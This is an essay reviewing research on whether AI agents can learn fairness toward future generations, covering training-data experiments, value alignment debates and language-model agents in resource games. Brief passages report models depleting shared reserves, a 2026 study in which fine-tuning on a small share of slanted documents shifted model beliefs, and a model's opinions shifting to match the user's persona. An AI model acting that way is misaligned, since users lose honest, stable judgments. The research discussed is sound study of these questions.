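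Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, tested whether people choose more generously when they know their choices will train an algorithm that decides for later people. In an online experiment, 322 students from Frankfurt worked in pairs. Each student first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, for the same tedious task, so neither had a better claim to the money. One member of each pair, the dictator, then chose between two ways of dividing points in each of 30 games.

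In one game, the selfish option gave the dictator 940 points and the receiver 150, while the generous option gave them 800 and 510. The dictator could therefore give up €1.40 to raise the receiver's payoff by €3.60. The players' interests conflicted like this in 18 of the 30 games. In most of the others, one player got the same amount either way or the "selfish" option was better for both.

The algorithm then made a 31st choice in the dictator's place. It was a random forest made up of ten decision trees, which sort choices by yes-or-no tests on the payoffs. Each tree learned from a random sample of the dictator's choices, and the algorithm chose the option that the most trees predicted. When the researchers trained the algorithm on 24 of a dictator's choices and tested it on the other six, it was right 82 percent of the time. Always predicting the selfish option would have been right about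 67 percent of the time.

The pair received the points from the algorithm's choice and from one of the dictator's 30 choices, picked at random. The algorithm's single choice therefore counted as much as all 30 of the dictator's choices together.

### Five versions of the experiment

In three versions, the dictator's choices also supplied half the training data for an algorithm that would decide for a later pair. The later dictator's choices supplied the other half. In two of these versions, the first pair also received a bonus equal to half of what the algorithm gave the later pair. The first dictator's bonus depended on the later dictator's payoff in one of them, but in the other there was a 50 percent chance that it would depend on the later receiver's payoff instead. The last version had no later pair, but the dictator and receiver had a 50 percent chance of swapping their payoffs from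 the algorithm's choice.

| Version | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No later pair | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Later pair | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Later pair, bonus, fixed roles | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Later pair, bonus, possible swap | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| No later pair, possible swap | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Telling dictators about the later pair made no detectable difference to how often they chose selfishly, though with only 34 dictators in each group, the data can't rule out a drop of up to about 7 percentage points. In 15 of the games, the generous option gave the pair more points in total, so anyone who cared equally about both members of the later pair would want the algorithm to learn generosity from those games. Yet dictators chose selfishly in them about as often with a later pair (50 percent) as without one (49 percent).

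Dictators became less selfish only when they might later get the receiver's share. Dictators with fixed roles were also affected by the algorithm's later choices, but they stood to gain from training it selfishly and did not become less selfish. The possibility of switching roles lowered the share of selfish choices by 14 percentage points overall and by 25 in games with a conflict.

Self-interest explains only part of the increase in the weight people put on the receiver's payoff. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that the possible swap should lead a purely selfish dictator to put a weight of 0.10 on that payoff. The figure is closer to 0.06 after accounting for the later dictator's half of the training data. The weights estimated from people's choices rose by more, from 0.34 to 0.51 when the dictator was ahead and from −0.04 to 0.25 when the dictator was behind.

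The researchers favor an explanation based on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own position in society. Uncertainty about their role may have led dictators to consider both positions. They also took longer to decide, 13.9 seconds on average compared with 9.9 when roles were fixed. Klockmann and colleagues acknowledge that anxious people may instead have exaggerated the risk of a swap.

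It is less clear that the dictators were thinking of later people. The possibility of a swap made choices somewhat less selfish even without a later pair. Adding the later pair lowered the selfish share by a further 5 percentage points, or 10 in games with a conflict, but neither difference is significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for multiple comparisons. Every generous choice also gave points to the receiver in the dictator's own pair, so it is impossible to tell from the choices whom the dictator wanted to help. The later pairs were also other students due to take part within days.

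### When many people train one algorithm

Most algorithms learn from many people at once. A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), varied how much influence each dictator had. The 34 dictators in the first row of the table are the same ones as in the other experiment's version without a later pair.

| Whose choices train the algorithm that decides for the dictator's pair | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict |
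|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The dictator's and one other person's | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Another person's (the dictator's train it for a different pair) | 70.9% | 68.5% |

Sharing the training with others made dictators more selfish, and sharing it with one person had nearly as much effect as sharing it with 99. The dictators in the last row had no influence on what the algorithm paid them, yet they were about as generous as those who trained it alone. This is evidence against the explanation that dictators with little influence on the algorithm took more immediately because they could no longer secure a good payoff from it later. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that sharing the training gives people an excuse to be selfish, because they feel less responsible for the result.

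Dictators' estimated social preferences changed with the number of people training the algorithm. When dictators were ahead, the estimated weight they put on the receiver's payoff was 0.39 if they trained the algorithm alone and 0.25 if a hundred people trained it. In one game, the dictator could take 940 and leave the receiver 150, or take 800 and leave 510. The second, more generous option is better for a dictator whose weight exceeds 0.28, so the average dictator would teach the algorithm to be generous when training it alone and selfish when a hundred people train it.

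A small share of the training data can still matter. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-32B on documents that attributed different motives to people who use AI. Models trained on documents about exploitative users expected less reciprocity in trust games and sent people less money than models trained on documents about helpful users. The models' beliefs shifted even when the antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training text. Those documents all pointed in the same direction, though, whereas a single selfish dictator among a hundred may be outweighed by the others.

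In both of Klockmann and colleagues' experiments, everyone knew that they were training an algorithm, so neither experiment isolates the effect of knowing this. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of that effect, in which people decided whether to accept offers in the ultimatum game. People changed their behaviour when they knew it would train an AI, and they acted more fairly, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

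The Frankfurt dictators may have been unusually generous from the start, because those who trained the algorithm alone put some weight on the receiver's payoff even when the receiver was ahead. Klockmann and colleagues note that researchers don't usually find this. Treiman warns that other people might train an AI with different aims. Either way, a developer who tells people about the training will record different behaviour from one who doesn't.

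### Whose fairness should an agent learn?

One answer is to find out what people think is fair and build that into the agent. Researchers can infer it from behaviour. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an AI learned about altruism from an online cooking game in which helping another chef took time away from a player's own orders. Researchers can also ask people directly. The Moral Machine survey, which Hauser suggests could be a foundation for machine morality, collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save, from millions of people in about 200 countries and territories. People in different cultures tended to agree on saving the lawful over the unlawful, but disagreed more about choosing between young and old, or between men and women.

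Having people train the algorithm is appealing partly on democratic grounds. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that programmers have no right to impose their own ethics on everyone else.

The main objection is that people can be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that facts about what people do or believe cannot establish what anyone ought to do, so an AI cannot become ethical just by learning from existing choices. In practice, it is also hard to tell which choices represent people's view of fairness. Dictators faced the same 30 games in both of Klockmann and colleagues' experiments, but the share of selfish choices ranged from 59 to 79 percent depending on who trained the algorithm and who might end up in which role.

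Developers who take the empirical route could probably train a fairer agent by using better data. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (2020) proposes selecting training data on ethical grounds. A developer could also use only choices that people made without knowing which role they would have. But whoever selects the data has already decided what counts as fair. Gabriel makes a similar point about correcting preferences that rest on ignorance or poor reasoning, which he says is no longer a strictly empirical approach.

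Better data would not remove the disagreements between cultures either. A self-driving car could perhaps follow local opinion, but all countries share one atmosphere, so they cannot each set their own limit on how much carbon dioxide it should hold.

The other, normative answer is to set a standard of fairness first and have the agent follow it even where people don't. Hauser points out that human altruism is often insensitive to how many people it helps or where help is most needed, and that self-serving bias can hinder long-term sacrifices. A machine doesn't have to copy these faults. Klockmann and colleagues also favour explicit ethical rules, because an algorithm that imitates people may reproduce their selfishness.

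But somebody has to choose the standard, and a few designers could end up imposing their views on everyone. One reply is that designers need not make this choice, and Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that people need to agree collectively on suitable principles. Baum replies that the empirical route doesn't avoid the problem, because its designers must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Different decisions can produce very different agents. The designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because what it decided would depend on how they had set it up.

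Both replies seem right, and together they are reasons to prefer a standard that people choose openly over one that developers infer from people's behaviour. Klockmann and colleagues worry that involving many citizens will weaken each person's sense of responsibility, but the binding vote in the Intergenerational Goods Game made people more restrained.

A dictator who trains an algorithm with 99 others bears the full cost of each generous choice but has little effect on what the algorithm learns, whereas a voter pays only if the majority votes to be generous. Asking people to vote on a rule that will bind all of them may therefore bring out more fairness than recording their individual choices, although nobody has tested this for an algorithm's rules.

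### People who supply no data

Later people pose a special problem for the empirical approach because developers cannot observe their choices or survey them. Baum uses the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Faster driving saves them time, but it uses more energy and harms the environment for everyone else. One study he cites found that programming alone could change a self-driving car's energy efficiency by 13 percent. If a developer has neglected living people who suffer from the pollution, they can complain and a better survey can include them, but future people cannot advocate for themselves, as Barrett and Schmidt note in *Longtermist political philosophy*.

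Baum treats whose views to include and how to learn them as separate questions. Even if we decide that the views of people who don't exist yet should count, we have no direct way to learn them.

The obvious substitute for future people's own preferences is what present people want for them. Gabriel observes that an AI that follows present people's preferences will protect future people only if present people care about them, and that present people are likely to care less about more distant generations. In Klockmann and colleagues' experiment, merely telling dictators about people who would come a few days later did not make them more generous. Dictators did become more generous when they had a chance of receiving a later person's payoff, but nobody can arrange that with someone born 200 years from now. Researchers could ask people to imagine that they might be born into any generation, but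 the answers would still be present people's guesses.

*ProgressGym* (2024) uses historical data to train AI systems to follow and predict changes in moral beliefs. It aims to prevent systems trained on today's preferences from preserving today's moral blind spots, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example of the moral progress AI systems should learn from. Systems trained this way might anticipate some of what later people will think. But developers would first have to make a normative judgement about which past changes were improvements, and they could not check the predictions against later people's views until those people were alive.

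A normative standard requires less information, because it can rest on later people's interests instead of their opinions. Gabriel notes that people broadly agree on the core elements of well-being, such as health, security, nutrition and shelter, despite some variation across time and place. People in 200 years will probably need clean water, whatever they think about fairness. A designer would still need a formula for weighing their water against a present person's income, and evidence about future needs cannot determine that weight.

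## Giving AI agents a preference for future generations

Hauser suggests giving AI agents a way to weigh the interests of future generations against those of people alive today, and using these agents in intergenerational dilemmas such as climate change. He notes that an AI agent has no principles of fairness unless somebody supplies them. A designer could therefore reward it for contributing to public goods or helping people live sustainably, rather than for increasing its own payoff.

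### Players, negotiators and rule-setters

An AI agent with a preference for future generations would decide how much to take from a shared resource. It could also help living people agree. Hauser cites a 2024 study by Tessler and colleagues in which an AI mediator helped citizens' assemblies find common ground on divisive political issues. He suggests using similar mediators, or AI negotiators for each side, when old and young people disagree about paying for clean energy or social care.

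Hauser expects more from AI as a rule-setter than as a player, because a player has to accept the existing rules. A central AI system could punish people who take too much, or adjust the prices of investments that benefit the young and the old. It could also predict how willing different groups are to cooperate and treat them accordingly. But he acknowledges that rule-setting is harder between generations. The AI that managed a common pool in Koster and colleagues' experiment could cut off a free rider and later tempt them back, but nobody can offer a past generation anything.

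Hauser also warns that people or other agents may take advantage of an altruistic agent. In the Intergenerational Goods Game, an agent that takes less doesn't directly raise the earnings of other players in its generation, but it lets them take more without depleting the pool. Five players can safely take 50 units between them, so if an agent takes nothing, the other four can take 12.5 each instead of 10. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some people in their groups of three took too much because they told themselves that the others would preserve the pool anyway. That excuse would be more convincing if people knew an agent would make up for their excess.

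Hauser also worries about energy use. Each generation could run more and more AI, partly for its own benefit and partly to find solutions for later generations, and use up resources faster without finding those solutions. This would be another intergenerational dilemma. He adds that hoping for a technological rescue can be a way to avoid making sacrifices today.

I think the energy objection applies more strongly to building new AI systems than to changing the goals of existing ones. If a company already uses an agent to plan deliveries, giving that agent some concern for later people adds little to its electricity use. A system built specially to solve an intergenerational dilemma has to help later people more than its energy use harms them, and Hauser doesn't estimate either.

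### Whom the agent counts

Suppose four of the five players in a generation take 10 units each, and the fifth, an AI agent, takes either 10 or 20. If it takes 10, the pool refills and the five players in the next generation can take 10 each. If it takes 20, the next generation gets nothing. The calculations that follow are mine, not Hauser's.

An inequity-averse agent that compares itself only with its contemporaries values taking 10 at 10. If it takes 20, it is ahead of each of them by 10, so it holds back only if

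10 > 20 − 10β

which means that β must exceed 1. Fehr and Schmidt rule out weights that high. If the agent compares itself only with its successors, taking 20 puts it ahead of each of them by 20. Taking 20 is then worth 20 − 20β, and the agent holds back once β exceeds 0.5. If it compares itself with all nine people, its average lead is (4 · 10 + 5 · 20)/9, or 15.6, and the threshold is 0.64.

The reference group matters even more for an altruist. An altruist that counts only its contemporaries takes 20 even with a w of 0.99, because they get 10 each whatever it does. If it counts successors, the threshold depends on whether w applies to their average payoff or their total.

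| Agent | Counts contemporaries | Counts successors | Counts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse | β > 1 | β > 0.5 | β > 0.64 |
| Altruistic, others' average payoff | never holds back | w > 0.5 | w > 0.64 |
| Altruistic, others' total payoff | never holds back | w > 0.17 | w > 0.17 |

The difference between averaging and adding up payoffs grows with the number of generations. Suppose restraint now would save the pool for ten later generations. An altruist that counts only its successors holds back if w exceeds 2 percent when it adds up their payoffs, but w must still exceed 50 percent when it averages them. Averaging makes the agent indifferent to how many people it would ruin, while adding can make it willing to demand almost any sacrifice from the living. Hauser raises the second problem when he asks what an AI planner would owe to the current generation. The sacrifice is limited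 in this game, because taking less than a fair share doesn't help anyone if the others take theirs.

A universalising agent whose group is only its own generation would earn 20 if everyone in the group took 20, and 10 if everyone took 10. It therefore takes the full 20, however strong its preference for universalising.

Extending the group to all generations only partly solves this. An agent that inherits a full pool can reason that if everyone took 20, the pool would have been empty before its turn. Taking 20 is therefore worth (1 − κ) · 20 + κ · 0, and the agent holds back if κ exceeds 0.5. But nobody came before the first generation, so an agent in that generation still takes everything. A designer could have that agent imagine it was equally likely to belong to any of five generations. If everyone took 20, it would earn 4 on average, so it would hold back if κ exceeded 0.625.

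These thresholds all assume that the other four players hold back. If q is the probability that all four do, and the pool is lost otherwise, the inequity-averse agent that counts successors needs a β above 1/(1 + q). With people who each cooperate 68 percent of the time, q is about 21 percent, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.82. For the altruist that adds up its successors' payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.48. An agent that counts its successors can therefore still empty the pool if it doubts that the other players will all hold back.

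### Artificial agents in similar games

Hauser noted in 2025 that researchers studying how people and AI interact had not yet focused on intergenerational dilemmas. In *GroupDynamics*, Nogueira, Paiva and colleagues ran the closest experiment, which put simple artificial agents into a version of the Intergenerational Goods Game during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of 109 people played with two agents that posed as people. The pool held 60 units, each player could take up to 20, and the agents took a random amount between 6 and 10, give or take 1.

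The participants played four rounds, each on a different planet. Some found the second planet already ruined by an earlier generation, but this did not significantly change how often they took 10 or less afterwards. Participants who saw graphs of earlier generations' behaviour cooperated less than those who didn't, contrary to the researchers' expectations. That result (p = 0.04) is weak evidence because it is one of three main comparisons. The experiment also can't show whether fair agents make people more restrained, since every participant had the same kind of partners.

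Language models do not seem to have played the Intergenerational Goods Game yet, but they have played other games in which present choices can leave everyone worse off later. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3 shared an energy reserve. Each agent produced electricity by day, needed it at night and was told to keep its own supply running. It could store its surplus, contribute to the reserve, draw on it or reduce its demand. The reserve refilled fastest at a middle level and more slowly as the agents drained it below that.

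All three models kept the reserve healthy when total demand did not exceed its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, their requests in the first 12 rounds exceeded it by 4 to 48 percent. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, and the agents' own supply later fell too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that even self-interested players with a discount factor of 0.95 would have sustained the reserve. The models behaved more like self-interested players who care less about later rounds than that.

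Distrust may have contributed, since the agents couldn't talk or see one another's withdrawals. But if a model drains a reserve it will need itself, a designer can't expect it to preserve one for someone else by default. *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025) also finds that language models often deplete shared resources early.

Instructions can change how well AI agents preserve a shared resource. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (2025), Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini agents build clean industry, dirty industry or weapons, and attack their neighbours. Dirty industry and weapons use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. When the researchers told every agent to build clean industry and restore the biosphere, several agents survived to the end in all 50 runs. Without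 a suggested strategy, this happened in 39 percent of runs, and the biosphere collapsed in the rest.

The agents without a strategy may have lacked foresight more than goodwill. Each agent received a forecast of the biosphere's decline. The forecasts covered an average of 7.2 turns in the runs that survived and 3.4 in those that collapsed. The game also gives some support to Hauser's worry about exploitation. When the researchers mixed seven strategies, agents with the clean strategy survived for the shortest time on average, and agents told to ignore depletion and attack weaker neighbours survived the longest.

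In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a later version with GPT-5 mini and falsely told the agents that clean industry could restore the biosphere. In some runs, the agents also learned how much of the biosphere was left. When the biosphere was large at the start, agents with this information left 57 percent of it intact, while agents without it left 73 percent. (The abstract suggests the opposite, that the information reduced depletion.) There were only five runs of each kind, but the agents seem to have preserved the biosphere mainly to protect themselves, and so used more of it when they knew that plenty was left.

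A large remaining stock is also poor evidence of concern for others. When agents could announce their next attack, more of the biosphere was left at the end, and the share of runs in which it collapsed fell from 40 to 7 percent, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65 to 35 percent.

### Green opinions

Language models often express strong concern for the environment when asked. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models questions from a long-running German survey. Two items mention later generations, one about worrying over the environmental conditions "we leave for future generations" and the other about each person's responsibility to leave them an environment worth living in. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both of the survey's scales, which measure feelings and beliefs about the environment, and four scored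 lower on both.

The models' answers were less pro-environmental when the question was about money. Most put the appropriate price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide between €50 and €200, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of €300. Eleven models gave figures of up to €100, close to the market price of European emission permits, so they may have been repeating a familiar number instead of estimating the harm to future generations. Across models, willingness to pay was only weakly related to the other measures.

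The models' opinions also changed with the user. Kunkel and colleagues told three of the models that the user was, for example, a chief financial officer or an employee of an environmental organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by an average of 1.9 points on a map with two 10-point scales, and GPT-5.2's by 0.7. An agent that adopts its user's views would protect future generations only if the user already wanted to.

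Even stable opinions would be weak evidence of how an agent acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares three models' choices in 15 preference tests, ten of them established, with their behaviour in three social dilemmas. The tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas, but a formula fitted to one dilemma helped somewhat to predict behaviour in the others.

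Each choice in these dilemmas also changes an environmental score, which pays neither player and has its own weight in the fitted formula. The score is similar to an absent beneficiary, since a player that gives up money to raise it can't be doing so for its own payoff or its partner's. If the score were replaced with payments to later players, the dilemmas would test concern for successors.

### Learning from people who have not arrived

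A designer who has chosen the right reference group still has to train the agent. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents learned restraint only when the penalty for getting ahead came immediately, and future generations have no rewards yet at that moment. If the designer counts their rewards as zero, the agent is always ahead of them. The penalty then reduces everything the agent earns by the same proportion, so destroying a patch of apples is no less attractive relative to sparing it.

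In a simulator, the designer can let the successors play before updating the agent and then reward it for what they earned. But ordinary discounting would remove most of this reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Demir and colleagues used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as an immediate one. So the designer would have to exempt the successors' rewards from discounting, and the agent would still have to work out which of its actions had helped them.

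Outside a simulator, the designer needs a substitute for successors' rewards, such as the amount of the resource left over. But an agent rewarded for leaving some of the resource will do so even when nobody follows, or when later people need something else more. A model that predicts successors' rewards would be a better guide if it were accurate. Relying on such estimates is risky, since Mohamed and colleagues' agents stopped harvesting when they had to estimate other agents' prospects from a limited view.

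Fine-tuning a language model on worked examples avoids the delay, because the designer can calculate the right answer for each example in advance. Lu and colleagues did this with 400 examples involving contemporaries. A similar set could include successors, but the model might learn "take 10" as the usual answer. Their self-interested agent seems to have learned a usual answer in this way instead of its formula.

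### How quickly the future fades

Even an agent that counts later people may give them little weight because they live far in the future. Suppose an altruistic agent can give up 10 units today so that people a century from now gain 50 in total. Without discounting, it does so if its altruistic weight w exceeds 0.17. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the 50 units are worth 18.5 today and the threshold rises to 0.35. At 3 percent, they are worth 2.6 and the threshold is 0.79. A designer could therefore give an agent a high altruistic weight and cancel most of its effect with a discount rate that looks harmless.

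A designer has good reason to give later gains less weight if the people who would receive them may never exist or will be richer. But the designer can put their probability of existing and their income into the formula directly. Discounting people's welfare merely because it comes later is much more controversial.

Language models look patient in questionnaires. According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), their answers to a standard set of 27 questions imply much lower discount rates than people's. The questionnaire assumes that an amount A, received after D days, is worth

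A / (1 + kD)

today. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in a control group. For these models, $100 a year from now is worth about $63 today, while for the people it is worth about $17. The questionnaire covers delays of only about six months, but if the formula held for a century, the models would value the $100 at $1.70.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later follow a curve of the same shape, called hyperbolic, and that this shape fits larger models better. The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve with a high discount rate (k) falls steeply at first.

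This patience doesn't carry over well to other settings. In Cook and colleagues' job-search task, models often seemed to discount heavily from one day to the next, and the agents sharing an energy reserve acted as if later rounds mattered little. All of these measures also concern the model's own money or supply, and an agent can be patient about its own income but indifferent to its successors, or the reverse.

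### Tests with successors

A developer could test an agent for a preference about future generations by having it choose last in the Intergenerational Goods Game, after learning what the other four players took, so that it doesn't have to guess what they will do. The table shows what three kinds of agent would take. The altruist puts a weight (w) of 0.25 on its successors' total payoff and counts only the next generation.

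| Situation | Egoist | Habit of taking a fair share | Altruist that counts successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others took 40, successors follow | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Others took 40, final generation | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Others took 60, so the pool is already lost | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Others took 42, successors follow | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Others took 30, successors follow | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In the ordinary situation in the first row, habit and altruism lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices in the final generation and when the pool is already lost, because an agent that cares about successors has no reason to hold back when restraint can't help anyone. Nearly two thirds of Bayle and colleagues' participants held back even in the last generation, and several language models paid into Huynh and colleagues' disaster fund when there was no disaster to prevent, so a developer should expect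 agents to fail these tests. When the others have taken 42, an agent has to take less than its usual 10 to save the pool, so one that acts out of habit will destroy it.

The developer should also vary the number of successors and how rich they will be, since an agent that adds up payoffs should respond to their number, and an inequity-averse agent should respond to their wealth. Renaming the actions would show whether the agent has merely learned to choose an action by its name.

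Developers can also test the agent in mixed groups, where it plays many games with people or with models from other companies, to see whether its partners learn to take more because it makes up the difference. The agent might pass every test in the table and still be a poor choice for such a group.

Another test is to instruct the agent to care only about its own payoff. If it then takes 20, it may still care about later people by default, but anyone who writes its instructions can override that preference. Huynh and colleagues' results suggest that this would be easy with some current models. Instructing an agent that fails the other tests to care about everyone who will ever play would show whether it lacks concern for later people or can't work out how to help them.

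The successors should be real if possible. A language model that recognises an experiment has good reason to think that nobody will inherit the pool, so it may choose whatever looks best to the experimenter. Researchers could pay later human participants from what the agent leaves, as Hauser and colleagues did with human players, and tell the agent that they will do so.

### One lapse in fifty decisions

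An agent with the right preference also has to act on it nearly every time. Five agents that renew the pool ten times make 50 decisions. If each agent holds back with probability r, independently of the others, and a single lapse destroys the pool, the pool survives with probability r^50. For a 95 percent chance of survival, r has to be 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9 percent. If r is 99 percent, the pool survives only 61 percent of the time, and if r is 95 percent, it survives 8 percent.

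Agents could leave a margin for error by normally taking 7.5 units each instead of 10. The group could then tolerate one player who takes 20. With a binding vote, it could tolerate two unrestrained players, because the three restrained voters can overrule them. The table gives the reliability each agent needs for a 95 percent chance of ten renewals.

| Arrangement | Restraint needed from each agent |
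|---|---|
| Each takes 10, and one lapse is fatal | 99.9% |
| Each takes 7.5, and two lapses are fatal | 97.7% |
| Binding vote, independent agents | 91.7% |
| Binding vote, five copies that always choose alike | 99.5% |

The last row matters because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A prompt that confuses one copy into voting for 20 may confuse all five, and then the vote gives no protection. Five models from different developers would be safer voters than five copies of a slightly better model.

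A binding vote would also help with exploitation. Hauser recommends combining altruistic agents with rules that stop others from taking advantage of them, and under a binding vote nobody can take what an agent leaves. Where a vote isn't possible, a central authority could fine players who take too much. An egoist in this game gains 10 units by taking 20 instead of a fair share, so a fine of slightly more than 10 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. An automatic fine would also avoid two problems that Lohse and Waichman's participants faced, who had to pay to punish one another and could not be sure that anyone would.

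Rules cannot entirely replace a preference for future generations, because present people or their agents still have to adopt the rules. Five egoists would vote to take 20 units each, and an AI rule-setter that maximises what current players keep would allow it. Rules also have to cover nearly everyone. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, when the vote bound only three of the five players, the other two could still ruin the pool. A company whose agents ignored a shared limit could do the same damage.
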